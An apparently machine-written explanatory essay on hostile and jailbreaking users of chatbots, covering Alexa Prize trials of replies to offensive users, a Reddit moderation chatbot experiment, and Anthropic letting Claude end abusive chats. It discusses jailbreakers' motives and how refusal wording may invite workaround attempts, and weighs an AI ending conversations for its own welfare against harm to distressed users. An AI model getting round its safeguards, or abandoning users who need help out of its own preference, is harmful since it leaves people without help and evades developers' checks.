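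Some users do mean harm. Microsoft's chatbot Zo responded to people who expressed suicidal thoughts by offering a link to a helpline. Trolls discovered this and pretended to be in distress so that emergency services would go to other people's homes. Microsoft had to stop offering the service. The trolls were using the chatbot against other people, which is very different from kicking a robot to see what it does.

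The early jailbreakers worried about others using assistants for phone scams, targeted phishing emails and automated hacking. These are plausible reasons to jailbreak an assistant, but the interviews can't show how many people have them. A criminal who wants a convincing scam email may not care how the assistant reacts to being provoked, so we can learn little about that person from the robot studies.

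### How the chat setting changes people's motives

Anonymity makes the robot studies a worse guide to why people abuse assistants. Pressure from other children was one motive for abusing the robot in the mall, but a person chatting alone has no companions to pressure them and no strangers to disapprove. Brinkman and Grudin cite a 2015 comparison in which 80% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot contained profanity, compared with 15% of instant-message conversations between people. People may feel freer to swear when no human will judge them, though they may also visit Cleverbot because they are in the mood to be silly. Anonymity matters less to people who jailbreak for credit, because they want others to know who did it.

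The lack of a visible victim also weakens the comparison, especially for jailbreaking. Some of the children attacked a robot they thought was aware of the attack, but jailbreakers may never feel they have anyone to hurt, so there is less reason to suspect that they lack empathy. One interviewee said of getting a private chatbot to say something rude, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" He did object to tricking public bots into insulting other people, as happened when Tay insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of an online harassment campaign.

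By contrast, the ability to retry freely makes the mall study a better guide. A child could step in front of the robot again and again, and a chat user can keep sending messages or start a new conversation. People who are playing can continue until they get bored, so how interesting the responses are matters a great deal. The jailbreakers usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Attacks on delivery robots are a worse comparison, because someone who throws a robot off a bridge can't do it again with the same robot and may be arrested.

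The robot studies are a good guide to why people join in, but they don't show well how far the behaviour can spread online. The people who provoked Tay, like the children in the mall, could see others succeeding and enjoying themselves. A jailbreak posted online, however, can reach thousands of people in a day, and they can copy it.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps the developer block it for everyone. Early jailbreakers saw their methods stop working from one week to the next. People who wanted a laugh or a viral post lose little when this happens, and those who wanted to warn the public want it to happen. But someone who needs a jailbreak to keep working, whether to run a scam or just to write a novel, has a reason to keep it secret. Published jailbreaks therefore probably make jailbreakers as a whole look more playful and public-spirited than they are.

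## Which replies to hostile users work in chat?

Of the replies researchers have tested on real users, politely declining and then changing the subject has the best record. In the larger of two live trials, changing the subject roughly halved the share of people who were offensive again. But both trials date from around 2020, used a voice chatbot far simpler than today's assistants, and measured only what people did in the rest of the same conversation. We can learn little about jailbreaking from these results, because a calm reply doesn't stop someone from wanting a forbidden answer.

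### Two trials with Alexa users

The Alexa Prize was an Amazon competition in which university teams tested their chatbots on the public. Anyone in the United States who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the competing bots at random. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Stanford's entry, Chirpy Cardinal, which talked about films, music and everyday life.

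When a user said something offensive, the bot responded in one of four ways:

- It asked for a reason: "Why did you say that?"
- It politely declined: "I'd rather not talk about that."
- It objected, telling the user that the remark was inappropriate.
- It sympathised: "If I could talk about it I would, but I really couldn't."

After objecting or sympathising, the bot always changed the subject, for example by asking about the user's favourite musician. The team tested polite refusals with and without a change of subject, and added the user's name to some replies.

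Three members of the team then ran a larger trial from May to August 2020. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) covers 13,276 conversations containing offensive remarks from that trial. The bot used one type of reply throughout each conversation. The table gives the re-offence rate for each type in both trials.

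| Reply | First trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why | 52% | 95% |
| Ask why, using the user's name | 64% | 95% |
| Politely decline | 55% | 92% |
| Politely decline, using the name | 39% | 94% |
| Politely decline and change the subject | 58% | 47% |
| Politely decline, using the name, and change the subject | 35% | 41% |
| Object and change the subject | 57% | 47% |
| Sympathise and change the subject | 46% | 43% |

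In the first trial, using the person's name seemed to help when the bot declined but make things worse when it asked why. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that users who are addressed by name and asked to explain themselves feel a need to defend what they said, which prolongs the argument. But the margins of error for asking why with and without the name overlapped slightly, and there was no difference between the two in the larger trial.

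The larger trial instead suggested that changing the subject reduces repeated abuse. When the bot changed the subject, fewer than half of users were offensive again, compared with more than nine in ten when it didn't, whatever else it said.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ most on whether changing the subject helps. Adding a new subject to a polite refusal made no clear difference in the first trial (55% versus 58%) but cut the re-offence rate from 92% to 47% in the second.

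Some of the gap may come from how the researchers detected offence. In the larger trial, the bot responded only to remarks that were very likely to be offensive, and 92% of the remarks it picked out in a test sample were. To count re-offences, the researchers used a looser test that caught every offensive remark in their sample, but about 17% of the remarks it flagged were not offensive. So the larger trial may have started with more hostile users and then judged them more strictly. This could explain why its re-offence rates after plain refusals were so high, but not why changing the subject helped in only one of the trials.

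The larger trial deserves more weight on this point because it had between 836 and 1,859 conversations for each type of reply, and its margins of error were several times smaller than the first trial's.

The study's other measurements suggest that changing the subject works by keeping users talking without abuse. After a plain refusal, users who offended again nearly always did so in their very next remark. The few who didn't offend again ended the conversation almost immediately, so hardly anybody stayed and talked politely. When the bot changed the subject, users who offended again did so after about seven turns, and the others carried on for about 13 more turns.

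Unlike a plain refusal, a question about musicians gives the user something easy to respond to other than the offensive topic. It also keeps them talking for longer, so they have more chances to offend again and the researchers have more chances to record a false alarm. The re-offence rates could therefore understate the benefit of changing the subject.

The evidence for using the user's name is weaker. The re-offence rate was six points lower when the bot used the name and changed the subject, but the bot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one. People who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be more cooperative to begin with, which might explain the lower rate.

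### Would the same replies work today?

An assistant that can understand an explanation might do better by asking why a user was hostile. Chirpy Cardinal said "OK" to whatever explanation the user gave, then changed the subject. If someone had sworn because the bot kept misunderstanding them, explaining this would have made no difference. An honest answer could also count as another offence if it contained a swear word.

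People also use today's assistants for more than chat. Users in the larger trial had only asked for a chat, and more than half of their offensive remarks were sexual. A question about musicians may work well on someone making obscene remarks out of boredom, but it would infuriate an accountant who has just sworn at an assistant for breaking a spreadsheet.

For the accountant, a new attempt at the problem might work like a new subject. The assistant could ignore the swearing and ask which cell first shows the wrong total. This also gives the user something easy to respond to, and it might help fix the spreadsheet. Neither Alexa trial tested this, but it fits Searchable's finding that about half of hostile messages follow a mistake by the assistant.

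Chirpy Cardinal already made a crude version of this distinction by apologising in response to remarks that were more critical than offensive, such as "you are not very smart". Paranjape and colleagues didn't report a separate re-offence rate for those users.

### What onlookers prefer

People who read an exchange don't necessarily prefer the reply that stops the abuse. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser wrote 109 typical examples of sexual harassment based on real customers' conversations. They sent these to chatbots, including Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana, and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 online workers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

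Polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.48, followed by no reply at all (0.45), telling the user off (0.42) and deliberately changing the subject (0.41). Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, both at 0.34.

The reply that onlookers rated highest closely resembles the plain refusal after which 92% of users in the larger Alexa trial offended again. Onlookers gave only middling ratings to the type of reply closest to changing the subject. That match is inexact, though, because the topic shifts they rated could be sharp, such as "We were discussing you, not me."

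The two studies measure different things, and a company may care about both. A child who hears a parent harass a smart speaker also hears the reply. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a UNESCO report arguing that submissive or flirtatious replies from female-sounding assistants reinforce the idea that women are subservient. Li and colleagues worry that their own most effective replies could have a similar effect. If an assistant with a female voice never calls a remark offensive, users may come to expect women to let such remarks pass too.

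In the trial, users re-offended at almost the same rate whether the bot objected to the remark or politely declined to discuss it, as long as it then changed the subject. This suggests that an assistant could say a remark was out of line without provoking more abuse, at least in these conditions. The objections were mild, so a lecture might still do so.

No single type of reply suited every rater or situation. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average score of 0.31, while younger groups gave them about 0.43 to 0.45. Evasive answers, such as claiming to be too new to know, scored well after a demand for sex but poorly after a question about the bot's gender or sexuality. The averages differed little compared with the spread of individual ratings, so we shouldn't read much into small differences in rank.

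Commercial assistants in 2018 rarely gave a polite refusal, the reply that people rated highest. Cortana did so 17% of the time and Alexa only 2%. They more often played along, joked or said they didn't know.

### Does empathy help?

Li and colleagues also tested a finding by Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), who compared avoidance, empathy and counterattack as replies to verbal abuse. That study measured whether each reply produced emotions known to reduce aggression, and empathy did best. But its participants were volunteers who knew they weren't anonymous, and they reported their own emotions. Cercas Curry and Rieser point out that Chin and Yi had told participants in an earlier experiment to abuse the chatbot. People who insult a chatbot on instruction may be more likely to feel guilty when it responds kindly than people who do it for fun.

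Among real Alexa users, empathetic replies had at most a small advantage over polite refusals. In the larger trial, 43% of users re-offended after an empathetic reply that changed the subject, compared with 47% after a polite refusal that did the same. Li and colleagues didn't correct this comparison for the number of tests they ran, and they say it needs more data. The first trial found a larger gap in the same direction, 46% compared with 58%, so the benefit may well be real.

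In these trials, an "empathetic" bot sympathised with the user's wish to talk about something inappropriate and apologised for disappointing them, but didn't ask how they were feeling. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant should say "that sounds frustrating" to somebody who is angry about a mistake.

### Does a good conversation change what people do later?

The Alexa trials can't show whether users who stopped being offensive behaved any better the next day. A more recent experiment followed people for a month, but they had been hostile to other people rather than to a chatbot.

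Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven communities on Reddit, a discussion site. When moderators removed someone's comment and a toxicity detector also flagged it, the researchers invited that person to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. About 12% accepted, giving 893 unpaid participants. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group that never received a message from the chatbot. The other participants had 553 conversations with it between August 2023 and April 2024, first with GPT-3.5 and later with GPT-4.

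In the conversations, about a fifth of participants reflected on their own behaviour, and several promised to do better or asked for advice. One who had insulted a stranger admitted to having "said something I shouldn't have."

Yet the chatbots had no detectable effect on what people did next. Foote and colleagues compared how much people posted and how toxic their comments were in the four weeks before and after the removed comment. They also checked whether moderators removed any more of their comments and, for later participants, whether Reddit suspended them. None of these outcomes differed significantly from the control group's, even when the researchers combined all versions of the chatbot.

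The experiment could have missed a small improvement. Most people who post toxic comments do so only occasionally, which leaves little room to improve. Those who had been more toxic before the study tended to have more hostile conversations, so the friendliest conversations may have been with people who were unlikely to offend again anyway. The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side.

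Still, the result is a reason not to judge an assistant by how a hostile conversation ends. Some of these people sounded sincerely sorry, so a company that counted apologies would have concluded that the chatbots worked, but people who had reflective conversations didn't improve measurably more than the others.

### Asking why, again

The first version of the Reddit chatbot opened by asking people why they had written the comment that moderators had removed. Many became defensive or found it condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

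The researchers then rewrote the chatbot to be more casual. It asked what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had ever done something online they weren't proud of. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%.

This fits with the high re-offence rates after Chirpy Cardinal asked why. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the old or new version, and they also changed the invitation. About 20% of people accepted the original invitation, which mentioned the removed comment, compared with 9% for the vaguer one. People who were still angry about losing their comment may have accepted the original invitation so they could argue about it, but ignored the vaguer one. So the new opening question may explain only part of the improvement.

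### What happened to the trolls

About a fifth of the Reddit conversations included hostility towards the chatbot, such as swearing, dismissive remarks or attempts to jailbreak it. The chatbots stayed calm and kept encouraging people to reflect. Sometimes this brought the conversation back on track, but in many other cases the person gave up. Foote and colleagues write that people who tried trolling "quickly got bored".

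A chatbot that never gets upset may give trolls little reason to continue. This would also explain why, in the robot studies, children kept provoking robots whose reactions they enjoyed. Staying calm may even work better for a chatbot than for a robot, because a child can still enjoy pushing a robot that doesn't respond.

The experiment doesn't prove that calmness bored the trolls, because all the chatbots were calm. Trolls might have left an angry chatbot just as quickly. These users had also accepted a chatbot's invitation to discuss their behavior, rather than seeking out a chatbot to abuse, and many people would find that conversation dull however the chatbot replied.

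### Letting the assistant end the conversation

Some assistants can also end a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company did this mainly as part of its research on AI welfare. The company is very uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers letting it leave a potentially distressing conversation an easy precaution.

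In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred not to help with harmful tasks and showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when real users asked for harmful content. It also tended to end simulated conversations when given the option. This mostly happened when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

The feature follows the same order. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks Claude to end it. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic says most people will never see Claude end a conversation.

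Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced its rule against cruelty to its models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the company enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, and that the rule doesn't mention bans. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which now includes the rule, allows the company to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking the policy, so someone who is cruel to Claude could lose their account.

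Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often this will happen. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers violations of all its policies and predates the rule on cruelty.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash against the rule and a debate about whether software should be treated like a person. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If they're right, the case for ending abusive conversations depends on whether it helps users.

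### Is a closed chat a cost or a prize?

A user loses very little when the assistant ends a chat. They can't send more messages in that conversation, but they can start a new one immediately, and their other conversations are unaffected. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

Suppose Priya has spent three hours writing a report with Claude. After a string of mistakes, she loses her temper and becomes so abusive that Claude ends the chat. If she couldn't edit her earlier messages, she would lose three hours of context. Tom, who opened the app to see whether he could make Claude quit, would lose nothing he cared about and would have a screenshot to show his friends. Removing the option to edit would therefore mostly punish people who value the conversation, like Priya.

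Tom might even see a closed chat as a prize. It's rare, it shows that he got a reaction from Claude, and he can try again immediately. Similarly, children treated the tortoise-shaped robot's hiding as a reward when it lasted only seven seconds. Because Claude closes a chat only as a last resort, Tom has to keep up the abuse through several attempts to redirect him. That may bore him before he gets his screenshot, but it also means Claude receives more abuse in each conversation.

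Anthropic lets Claude close chats to protect Claude's welfare. If Claude can be distressed, closing a chat spares it the rest of that conversation, but the user can open another and start again. The feature therefore protects Claude only to the extent that users give up.

The re-offence rate can't show whether ending chats works. Users can't re-offend in a closed conversation, so the rate would be zero even if they all opened new chats and continued the abuse. Researchers would have to follow accounts instead. A company could randomly choose which persistently abusive conversations Claude ends and which it continues to redirect, then compare how many abusive messages each group of users sends over the next month. If ending a chat rewards abuse, users whose chats were ended should send more.

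Making hostile users wait before opening a new chat would make abuse more inconvenient. But it would also stop Priya from finishing her report, and Tom could switch to another company's assistant while he waited.

### People who swear because they are in distress

Abusive messages sometimes come from people who need help. One of the Reddit participants, explaining why they lashed out at strangers, told the chatbot, "I'm lonely and have no one to talk to". Someone like this might lash out at an assistant too, and if it ended the conversation, that would be another rejection.

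Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk covers the most dangerous cases only if Claude recognises them. To use invented numbers, suppose that abuse would normally lead Claude to end chats with 100,000 people, that one in 200 of them is in immediate danger, and that Claude recognises nine out of ten of those. Claude would still cut off 50 of the 500 people in danger. A rare error can affect many people when an assistant has a huge number of users.

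The exception also doesn't cover people who are miserable without being in immediate danger. The lonely Reddit user might be one of them.

Changing the subject is risky when a user may be in distress. If someone says they hate their fucking life, an assistant that responds only to the swearing and asks about their favourite musician has failed them badly. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, warn that an inappropriate response to a user in crisis can be life-threatening. The exchange would still count as a success under the re-offence rate if the person then gave up and named a musician.

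Leaving a conversation with someone who is suicidal is a worse mistake than staying with someone who is merely being cruel, because the suicidal person might die, while the cruel one would send Claude more insults. Even somebody who takes AI welfare seriously could reasonably want Claude to stay whenever it's in doubt. Trolls could exploit this by pretending to be in distress, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Zo, but putting up with a few more trolls seems acceptable.

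Because users can open a new chat immediately, ending a conversation is a weak deterrent, but a distressed person whom Claude has wrongly cut off can also come straight back. A lockout would deter Tom a little more but could leave that person with nobody to talk to. An assistant could further reduce the risk to distressed users by showing helpline details whenever it closes a chat.

### Jailbreak attempts need different replies

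A calm, dull reply denies trolls most of what they want, but someone seeking a recipe for a dangerous chemical loses nothing by it and can reword the request if the first attempt fails.

Calm replies may still help with people who jailbreak for fun. Some of the Reddit users who gave up had been trying to jailbreak the chatbot, but they had little to gain by succeeding, since it was there to talk about online behaviour. People who treat jailbreaking as a puzzle may find a polite refusal more interesting than an angry one, because it shows that the chatbot's restrictions still hold.

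Some replies that work for abusive remarks could make jailbreaking worse. Chirpy Cardinal did fairly well with people making sexual remarks when it replied sympathetically that it would talk about the subject if it could. A jailbreaker could take the same words to mean that the assistant is willing and only a rule prevents it, which would encourage them to look for a way around the rule. The Alexa trials didn't test this, because there was no forbidden information for users to extract.

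The other replies change their value as well:

| Reply | To an insult | To a suspected jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why | Very high re-offence rate in the larger trial | Could identify a legitimate purpose, but people can lie |
| Change the subject | Roughly halved re-offending in the larger trial | Useless unless the new subject meets a real need |
| End the chat | Stops that conversation only | The user can edit the prompt and try again |

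The entries for jailbreaks are predictions, not results. Asking about the purpose should help most when the answer changes what the assistant can safely provide. If a novelist explains the plot behind a gory scene, the assistant can help write it. But someone who wants working malware can also claim to be a novelist, so the assistant shouldn't provide anything that would be dangerous if the explanation were false.

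Anthropic's rules also treat cruelty to its models and jailbreaking separately. The ban on cruelty is in a section about abusive conduct, next to bans on bullying people. Jailbreaking without permission comes under abuse of the platform, along with opening new accounts to get around a ban. Someone can break either rule without breaking the other, for example by jailbreaking a model politely.

The wording of a refusal probably matters most for people who did nothing wrong. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, hostile messages were more common after a refusal, and some of those users may have had an innocent request turned down. A refusal that says what the assistant can do instead gives them another way to continue the conversation, much as a question about musicians did for Alexa users. A company could test this by randomly varying the wording of its refusals and recording how many people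 insult the assistant, try a jailbreak or accept the alternative. It would need separate counts because a friendlier refusal could reduce insults but encourage more people to try again.

The best response to some users is to give them another way to get what they want. Anthropic acknowledges that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. It lets people in certain fields, such as security researchers, apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Researchers who pass the checks no longer need a jailbreak.
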